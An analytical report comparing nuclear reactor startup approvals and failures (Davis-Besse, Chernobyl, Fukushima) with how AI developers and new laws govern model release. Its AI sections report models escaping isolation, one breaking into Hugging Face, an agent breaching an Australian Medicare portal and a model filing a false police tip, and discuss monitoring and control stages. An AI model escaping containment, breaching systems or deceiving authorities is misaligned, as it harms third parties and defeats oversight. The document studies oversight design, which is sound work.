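Finland split the startup of its own EPR, Olkiluoto 3, into more stages. The operator, TVO, applied for permission to go critical on 8 December 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO applies to start up Olkiluoto EPR* (2021), and the Finnish regulator, STUK, agreed later that month. World Nuclear News' *TVO cleared to start up OL3 reactor* reports that STUK agreed because commissioning tests, including repeat tests after modifications, showed the plant working as planned. TVO then needed further permissions to go beyond 5, 30 and 60 percent of full power, according to European Nuclear Society's *STUK Has Granted TVO The Permission For Startup Olkiluoto-3*. Three regulators have thus chosen different sets of power levels for large water-cooled reactors, so engineering does not determine a single correct number of consents.

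In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can create a hold point when it judges that one is needed. Under licence condition 21, which covers commissioning, it can tell an operator not to continue with an activity without its written consent. It can also change or withdraw a consent later, according to ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). The standard licence also requires each site to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of whom must be independent of the operation and present at every meeting. A company that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR why. American guidance leaves the membership of a startup review board almost entirely to the company.

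Under the older US licensing system, the NRC often issued a low-power licence first, and the reactor then needed a full-power licence to go above 5 percent power. At Seabrook, the second licence came about nine months after a low-power test in which operators ignored a shutdown limit, though the company's own corrections took up most of that time. A second licence lets the regulator consider how the crew behaved at low power before it allows higher power.

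### Pilot reactors under the US Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy has recently approved several small test reactors without an NRC licence. Its Reactor Pilot Program began in June 2025, and the president set a target of having at least three reactors critical by 4 July 2026. A developer signs an agreement with the department and then needs approval for a safety design agreement, followed by preliminary and final safety analyses (Nuclear News, *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval*, 2026).

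Four reactors met the deadline. Garrish, in *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, gives the dates and power levels.

| Developer | Final safety analysis approved | First criticality | Heat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares | April 2026 | 4 June | Under 100 watts |
| Valar Atomics | 23 April 2026 | 18 June | 100 kilowatts, reached on 2 July |
| Deployable Energy | 11 June 2026 | 30 June | Under 1 watt |
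| Aalo Atomics | 30 April 2026 | 4 July | Under 10 watts |

A fifth reactor, built by Oklo in Texas, went critical on 5 August, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). The department had held a readiness review there and then issued a single authorisation for fuel loading, startup tests and operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, so it did not approve each stage separately.

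That is defensible at these power levels, since Vogtle 3 produces 34 million times as much heat as a 100-watt reactor. But the argument applies only to the first tests. Aalo plans to run at 30 megawatts in 2027, at least three million times the power of its 2026 test. Engineers can learn almost nothing about cooling or vibration at that level from a good result at 10 watts.

The U.S. Department of Energy's independence is a bigger concern. Its *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) described cutting the process from 17 steps to 11 and said that speed was essential, but also that safety came first and that the department's review was fundamentally similar to the NRC's. Both of these assurances may be true, but the same department had to approve the reactors and deliver at least three of them by a date the president had chosen. An official who refused to approve a reactor would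 therefore set back the department's own target.

### What an unbroken run of approvals is worth

Six Canadian reactors, four at Darlington and two at Bruce, have now passed all four refurbishment holds. Those 24 approvals and the three consents at Flamanville make 27 in total, and the published decisions include no refusals.

The closest the regulator came to refusing was outside the planned holds. In July 2021 the CNSC issued orders restricting restarts at several Canadian reactors, after tests found more hydrogen than expected in some pressure tubes, which hold the fuel. In September the Commission declined to authorise any of the affected restarts in advance and said it would consider each request on its own evidence, according to World Nuclear News' *CNSC confirms orders on CANDU restarts*. Because the problem was unexpected, no protocol specified what evidence from the operators would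 be enough.

The run of 27 approvals is some evidence of how often these regulators refuse. If they turned down one request in ten at random, the chance of 27 approvals in a row would be only 6 percent. If they turned down one in twenty, it would be 25 percent, so the record fits well with a low but real rate of refusal.

But the operator chooses when to request approval, and by then it knows the prerequisites and has been talking to the regulator's staff for months. A strict regulator whose applicants wait until they are ready would approve every request, and so would a regulator that signed whatever it received, so we can't use the approval rate to distinguish them.

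The changes an operator had to make before approval are better evidence of scrutiny. At Darlington 1, the staff added a requirement and checked that OPG had met it. EDF revised or supplemented both of its requests for higher power. The published decisions don't say who wanted the changes, but they are what one would expect if someone was reviewing the requests closely. The long list of deferred work at Darlington 4 suggests less scrutiny. To judge a consent system, outsiders need the record of questions, revisions, withdrawn requests and postponed items, which regulators seldom publish in full.

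An approval also covers only what the official examined. After Flamanville 3 entered service, EDF reported a large number of significant safety events, about a third of them at level 1, the lowest level above zero on the international scale. ASN attributed the vast majority to people and organisation, and few to equipment failures. ASNR reported that the number fell in 2025 but remained high compared with other French plants, mainly because control-room teams broke the operating rules. It also found that EDF had conducted the startup tests well. The files for the two power increases dealt mostly with the core, the tests and the equipment, so EDF could obtain both approvals while its crews were still making mistakes. Canada partly addresses this problem with prerequisites on staffing, training and procedures, but these confirm that operators have completed their training without measuring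 how they perform on shift.

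## How self-certification and regulator approval have failed

After a serious failure at a nuclear plant, investigators often publish details that an ordinary approval leaves out. They have closely examined three cases: the corrosion found in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002, and the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. None of these cases began with a decision to raise power in a new reactor. The first dispute at Davis-Besse was about when a running reactor had to shut down, although its restart was a clear case of release by consent. The Chernobyl crew was running a test left over from commissioning, and the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were decades old.

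These cases show what the people deciding knew, whose data they relied on and what they would have lost from a delay, all of which also matter in a reactor startup. The cases can't show how often each arrangement fails, because nobody examines the decisions that went well in the same detail.

### Early signs at Davis-Besse

For at least four years, neither the NRC's inspectors nor FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse reactor, noticed that acid was dissolving the lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was made of carbon steel 6 inches thick, and the control-rod mechanisms passed through it in metal tubes called nozzles. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat through carbon steel if it leaks and stays liquid. The NRC had known about this kind of corrosion since at least 1979. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, lists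 the signs that the inspectors and FirstEnergy missed.

| Sign | What changed | Why nobody pursued it |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from an unknown source | From about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair | It was below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Crews had seldom cleaned them before 1998, but did so 28 times by May 2001 | The company made the cleaning routine maintenance |
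| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times | NRC inspectors thought the company was dealing with it |
| Rust-coloured deposits on the lid | The company photographed them in 2000 | The company planned to clean the lid, and its records wrongly showed that it had |

A plant could comply with the leakage limit while a dangerous leak continued, because the NRC had set the limit in 1973 based on what instruments could measure at the time. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the worst damage had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

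The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, and it gave well-rated plants less attention at its regional meetings. Its regional office was busy with troubled plants, and the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for much of the time between 1997 and 2000. One resident inspector told investigators that he didn't remember seeing the photographs of the lid and wouldn't have thought them important if he had.

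Starting in the spring of 2000, NRC inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, and the leakage disappeared from their reports. The commissioners' 2026 decision to raise the threshold for documenting findings carries the same risk.

### The shutdown the NRC postponed

In the spring of 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles in a reactor's lid. Such cracks can let a nozzle shoot out of the lid, leaving a hole through which cooling water escapes. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Among the operators of the most vulnerable reactors, only those of Davis-Besse and one other plant did not plan to inspect by that date. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown, due to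 begin on 31 March 2002.

The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so its staff borrowed five safety principles from the guidance on licence amendments. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. The staff drafted a shutdown order, and on 21 November they sent it to the commissioners for information.

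At the end of November, NRC officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official told the auditors that the measures were "window dressing". The staff valued the dedicated operator, but they learned after approving the delay that this person would also have other duties.

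The NRC accepted the offer within days. It kept no record of the meeting at which it decided, and it did not send the company its reasons until December 2002.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002. On 6 March a crew was repairing a nozzle when it tipped over, although solid steel should have held it in place, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). Workers cleared away about 900 pounds of boric acid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. The acid had gone through the full thickness of the lid's carbon steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's water. The lining had begun to bulge and crack. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months.

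### Was the NRC wrong to wait?

The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, the company had warned the NRC that stopping early could be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio. By the company's figures, replacement electricity during an ordinary refuelling cost $23 million over 42 days. At that rate, an extra three-week shutdown would have cost about $11.5 million in electricity alone.

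The five commissioners rejected this finding in a letter the NRC (2003) published. They pointed out that the request of August 2001 had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that the nozzles did not pose a significant safety concern before 16 February. The inspection then found cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted. Nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion, and the commissioners thought it unfair to judge the decision by it.

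The commissioners were right that the delay did not cause the damage. Corrosion that had gone on for at least four years would have looked much the same 47 days earlier. But the NRC had let the reactor run based on an argument about cracks, when nobody had recently inspected all of the nozzles. The agency's estimate of the risk was also above the level it normally accepts, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low. NRC staff were right about the danger from cracks, but they missed the corrosion, and the plant was lucky that it did no worse damage.

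GAO found no records that supported or refuted what the Inspector General said about the NRC's motive. The NRC might have been able to clear itself if it had written down its reasons at the time. The commissioners conceded that it should have written them down.

GAO and the NRC also disagreed about how much proof the agency needed to order a shutdown. According to GAO, the NRC wanted proof of a leak first but could get it only by shutting the reactor down. The commissioners replied that they had to establish a leak only if they based the order on a breach of the plant's technical specifications. They could also have based it on a lack of reasonable assurance of safety, and said they would have done so if FirstEnergy had not justified a later shutdown date.

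### Penalties and the restart

FirstEnergy had given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency. It also paid a civil penalty of $5.45 million. Prosecutors charged three people with concealing facts and making false statements. Two were convicted and received probation, and a jury acquitted the third.

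The NRC separately banned four people from nuclear work for five years. A jury had convicted one of them in the criminal case, but the NRC's licensing board overturned his ban because the NRC had not shown that he knew his information was false. Individual penalties are therefore a weak deterrent when the written record doesn't show whether a false statement was an honest mistake or a lie.

The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, roughly 19 times as much as the two company penalties together. The NRC's strongest lever was therefore its control over the restart. In March 2002 it issued a confirmatory action letter, under which the reactor had to stay shut until the agency was satisfied. It also set up an oversight panel of officials from headquarters, the regional office and the plant's resident inspectors. The panel drew up a checklist that required the company to:

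- replace the lid and show that other safety equipment was sound;
- correct the programmes that had let the corrosion develop;
- show that the plant and its staff were ready to operate.

FirstEnergy bought a new lid for $47 million and replaced the plant's management. The panel held public meetings in the plant's home town and a neighbouring town to explain what it was checking. The NRC approved the restart in early 2004, about two years after the discovery, on condition that the company hire outsiders to assess the plant every year for five years. The NRC says its staff reviewed 20 of these assessments. In 2009 the agency was satisfied that the company had corrected its organisational problems.

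A year later, FirstEnergy found cracks in the new lid during an inspection that the NRC had made compulsory after 2002. Flaws had developed unusually fast in 24 nozzles. The boric acid had not yet weakened the lid, and the NRC required another replacement in 2011. Good management would not have revealed the cracks without a direct look at every nozzle, because engineers had not expected a lid only a few years old to crack so soon.

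### Who approved the Chernobyl test

On the night of 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl Unit 4 was testing a way to keep cooling water moving if the plant lost its outside electricity. The backup diesel generators took over a minute to reach full speed (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2016), and engineers hoped that the turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the pumps in the meantime. The plant should have shown that this worked before the reactor entered service in December 1983, but it had not. An attempt on Unit 3 in 1982 and further attempts in 1984 and 1985 had all failed.

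Chernobyl's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, approved the test programme, according to a Soviet document published by the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington. According to the same document, the plant should have cleared the programme with the reactor's designers and the regulator, but didn't.

The main international investigation, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, confirms that the chief engineer authorised the disconnection of the emergency cooling system. It also reprints the findings of a later Soviet commission, which concluded that the regulations did not require outside approval for such a test. The commission's account is more convincing on this point because it names the regulations it examined. The test thus had only internal approval, which was apparently all the rules required.

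One reason was that the plant treated the test as electrical work. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the team in charge of the test did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for reactor safety. The Soviet commission thought it was wrong to class the test as electrical, because it changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protective systems. The commission wanted the designers and the regulator to approve such tests in future.

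The plant's former deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, defended the programme in Nuclear Engineering International. He conceded that its section on safety measures looked blank, but said the staff had taken the necessary measures as preparatory work.

The crew then departed from the programme. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts of heat, but its power fell to 30 megawatts, and they went ahead even though they could raise it only to about 200. At this level, boiling in the core made the reactor unstable. At 1:23 am an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the control rods entered the core, their graphite sections briefly increased the reaction at the bottom, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

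Engineers had discovered this defect at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to limit how far crews could withdraw the rods, but never did. A reviewer from the design organisation might therefore have recognised the danger.

It is less clear that the Soviet regulator would have. The state had created it only three years earlier, inside the same system that built the plants and produced the electricity, and the authorities had approved the reactor's design even though it broke their own safety rules. The IAEA's advisers thought that independent review of the design and formal approval of changes would have done much to prevent the accident. But that depends on reviewers having the knowledge and freedom to object, and requiring the 1986 regulator's approval might have changed nothing.

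### Fukushima and the captured regulator

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off power to its cooling systems, causing three reactors to melt down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former science adviser to the government. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

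The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant, but the agency did not make TEPCO protect it. The commission called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It said this happened partly because TEPCO knew more than the officials overseeing it and used that advantage to weaken or postpone new rules.

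Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected to Kurokawa's suggestion that Japanese culture was at fault, because it would excuse the individuals who made the decisions. TEPCO at first said the tsunami was larger than anyone could have expected. In October 2012 it admitted that it could have prepared better, and that it had feared new safety measures would alarm the public and encourage lawsuits.

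In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees from the Fukushima accident. Three of the four judges reasoned that a sea wall built to the forecast available beforehand would probably not have stopped the tsunami, which was much larger than forecast. The fourth judge dissented. The ruling weakens the claim that a stricter regulator would have prevented the accident, but it doesn't show that the regulator at the time was independent.

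Japan abolished the agency in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry and has limits on staff returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the new authority refused a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The operator had earlier altered geological data in its application.

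### Six ways a decision fails

The same weaknesses appear in more than one of these cases, and each leaves signs that an overseer could look for.

| What goes wrong | Example | Sign to look for | Remedy tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider bears the cost of delay | FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling | The proposed safety date matches a commercial date | After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers reported limits on bypassing emergency protection, including a two-key system |
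| The reviewer depends on the applicant's data | The NRC relied on FirstEnergy's account of the lid | The reviewer has no recent measurement it can check | Compulsory inspection of every vulnerable lid, which found the cracks of 2010 |
| Approval dilutes responsibility | Soviet bodies could block a plant's decisions without answering for the results | Nobody can name the person accountable for the outcome | Prosecutions and bans after Davis-Besse, with mixed results |
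| The regulator lacks expertise or independence | NRC inspectors did not know what rust on the lid could mean, and Japan's regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Inspectors record a symptom but can't explain it, or report to officials who want the project to succeed | New training at the NRC and a new regulator in Japan |
| A notice becomes routine | The NRC collected operators' plans for controlling corrosion and cracking but seldom checked them | Written promises pile up with no record of verification | The NRC now audits a sample of each operator's commitments every three years |
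| The operator decides that a step is too minor for review | Chernobyl's managers treated the test as electrical work | A supposedly minor step switches off or alters a safety system | Independent approval of such changes, which the IAEA's advisers favoured |

The lessons of the first and third rows conflict. If the company bears the cost of waiting, someone else should be able to refuse approval. But the Soviet commission complained that plants could make almost no important decision without clearance from several outside bodies, and that this separated decisions from responsibility. Requiring more approvals can make that problem worse. The restart of Davis-Besse avoided most of this difficulty, because the company had to find and repair its own faults while one regulator set the conditions and could keep the reactor shut.

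An outside approver also needs evidence of its own. In the early 1990s French officials faced the same cracking problem as the NRC and required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling. The NRC had the power to require this too, but in 1997 it only wrote to operators asking for their plans. It judged existing inspections sufficient and never checked whether FirstEnergy had carried out any extra ones.

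A regulator can easily lose expertise when nothing seems to be wrong. To save money, the NRC closed the office that studied operating experience across the industry in 1999. In 2000 it dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion control because inspectors had rarely found time to use it. After Davis-Besse, a task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency set up a new clearing house for operating experience, where staff screen incoming reports daily.

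The NRC refused to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, as GAO had recommended, because it believed its existing guidance was sufficient. In its formal reply, the NRC (2004) also objected that GAO's account was unbalanced. GAO stood by the recommendation because NRC staff had found in September 2001 that the plant did not meet four of five principles, and nobody could later establish how, or whether, it met them by December.

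## AI developers deciding on their own expansions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers of frontier models, each decide for themselves when to give more people access to a model. In nuclear terms this is internal release. California and the European Union make developers publish or report some of their reasoning, but neither requires an official to approve a model before it goes out.

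### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest public description of a staged process. A model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. The checks in the table come from a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where the model runs | What OpenAI checks or requires | Main protection |
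|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet connection | Its strongest models keep trying to break the isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The company's ordinary systems | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easy it is to monitor | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' hands | Wider tests, simulated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside tests for the most capable models | The model's training, filters and later investigation |

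OpenAI regards letting staff use a model as a big change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Staff first test the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also replay records of past coding work to see how the model tends to act. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its reasoning, because a monitor can then catch it planning to cheat.

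The early stages of a reactor's startup are the least hazardous, but this isn't true of a frontier model. A new core at 1 percent power contains few fission products, whereas a newly trained model may already have most of the abilities it will have at release, without all of its safety training. Researchers may also run it on a larger scale than most customers would. OpenAI once ran 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not plan to release that model, so a rule covering only public release would not have applied to it.

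In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argued that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and feedback) continues. A full safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and said they were hard to make as rigorous as in nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its reviewers often lack the kind of design predictions that reviewers at Vogtle could compare with each measurement.

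### Who signs at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision to deploy a model, according to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy on severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to that appendix.

Staff prepare two reports for the decision. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests, each with an indicative threshold set in advance. The results help show whether the model has High capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, or Critical capability, which creates a new kind of threat. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the deployment could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the remaining risk. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment,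 and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a different form of release. A reactor's review board has much the same options when a result does not meet its criterion.

The panel can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it, since the panel "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to 日本時事新聞, the panel may check the decision at each stage, so its review is apparently not automatic.

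It is also unclear how stable the staffing behind these reports is. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to deploy a model after a full assessment, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The policy gave neither body a formal vote on a release. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports.

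Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on safety cases. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework applies when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards. A governance body inside the company must then find the safety case adequate before external release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it must also do so before large-scale internal use. The framework doesn't name the person who signs.

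### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has also adopted a hold of fixed length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He called the wait an experiment and a "first small step" towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems.

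Unlike the 96-hour holds at Nine Mile Point, this wait involves no regulatory review. It starts when training ends, and the commitment doesn't require the company to send anyone an evaluation. The company also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. Chernobyl's managers had similar freedom when they classified their test as electrical work.

A waiting period can reveal only the faults that appear before it ends. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a police website, and the company took about two months, more than four times as long as the waiting period, to detect and report it.

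In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) attacked the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He supposed, for argument's sake, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems began improving themselves, so the waits would total 84 days. His criticism is strong if the aim is to slow AI down, but two weeks could be useful for examining each model before relying on it if reviewers have already been collecting evidence, as they had at Darlington.

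### What the laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents. The state does not approve the framework, the report or the release.

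*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies then check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Requiring a company to follow its own safety rules is only as effective as the rules themselves. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. That gives a company a reason to promise less, or to put its more demanding promises in a document the law doesn't cover.

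OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law and describes it as meeting baseline legal requirements. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the detailed rules on evidence and decisions, can go beyond the law. If OpenAI released a model without giving its advisory group a Capabilities Report, it would break its own policy. A court might have to decide whether it had also broken California's law, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions Appendix B only as a source of "additional detail".

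The legal framework's one firm requirement is that OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This is a good practice, and resembles the French rule under which a consent can lapse if the plant changes. But OpenAI itself sets the acceptable level and judges whether its reasons still hold.

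New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued afterwards. The governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

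The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the strongest gate of the three. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on it, normally by the time of release. This is close to release by notice, because the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, but the report contains far more evidence than Southern Nuclear's letters to the NRC did. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models, impose fines and order a model off the market, so, like the NRC, it can stop something it did not approve.

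### Compared with a reactor's review board

| | Test review board at Vogtle | Developer's review body |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Acceptance criteria in a procedure available to inspectors about 60 days before the test | At OpenAI, indicative thresholds followed by "holistic judgment" |
| Independence | Members come from the operator, the designer and the architect-engineer, and the plant manager signs | At OpenAI, leadership appoints the panel and makes the decision |
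| Records open to inspectors | NRC inspectors can examine procedures, results and problem reports | The company publishes reports and may redact them |
| Penalty for a false statement | Fines, prosecution and bans from nuclear work | In California, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

OpenAI has a reason for leaving room for judgement in its criteria. It treats any one test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. A reactor's peaking factor at 50 percent power may be uncertain, but it doesn't rise because users have found new techniques.

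A developer can also be revising its criteria just when it receives a result that they must address. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, it disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cyberattacks. The company was rewriting the framework at the time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. As a precaution, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it prepared the new rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

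OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. By contrast, Southern Nuclear needed the NRC's permission to relax a technical specification at Vogtle.

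Neither body is very independent, and the person who signed at Vogtle also worked for the company. Some nuclear rules, however, make advice harder to ignore. In Britain, for example, nuclear operators must tell the regulator before rejecting a safety committee's advice. OpenAI documents its panel's reasoning and lets employees request a summary, but it doesn't specifically promise to tell an outsider when leadership rejects the panel's advice. A law could require this with little added burden.

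Developers publish a lot about their models. Anthropic's model reports run to hundreds of pages, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). California's SB 53 allows companies to redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets, but requires them to keep the full version for five years. It doesn't place state inspectors at the companies' sites. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to admit outside evaluators, but by agreement, such as the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, rather than under a legal right of entry.

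SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. At Davis-Besse, the long shutdown cost FirstEnergy far more than the penalties did. Under SB 53, California can't similarly keep a model off the market until a company corrects its account.

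### How late the notices came

The AI rules mostly allow more time for reporting than the Vogtle licence does.

| Rule | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 licence | 24 hours | The NRC |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |
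| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Two cases in 2026 show how long a government or a police force can wait to learn of an AI incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, more than two months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The website marked the false tip to police in Philadelphia as spam, but the police still called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in October 2026.

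A 24-hour rule would have shortened only the part of these delays that came after someone at the company recognised what had happened. The Vogtle rule has the same limit, but an engineer is more likely to notice a skipped test on a checklist than one strange action among the very many an AI agent takes. A good rule would therefore also set a deadline for searching the records of agents' actions.

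Developers can detect misbehaviour quickly when they are watching for it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI was closely monitoring its own training system, whereas the system affected in Australia belonged to someone else.

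The new laws might not have helped Australia much. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A break-in with minor direct effects would probably fall outside it. A report would also have gone to officials in California, who had no connection with the portal. The Australian case suggests that developers should have to notify the owner of the affected system, as well as the regulator, without waiting to find out how serious the harm was.

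OpenAI has a voluntary policy for disclosing incidents. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company also searches for incidents. These practices are useful, but Southern Nuclear had no choice about reporting a violation of its startup conditions.

### The developers' case

Developers know their models better than anyone else, and the models change quickly. Detailed tests written into law today might be useless in a year. California's approach reflects much of this argument. The argument is stronger for AI than for reactors, because nuclear engineers had decades of operating experience when they wrote their test criteria.

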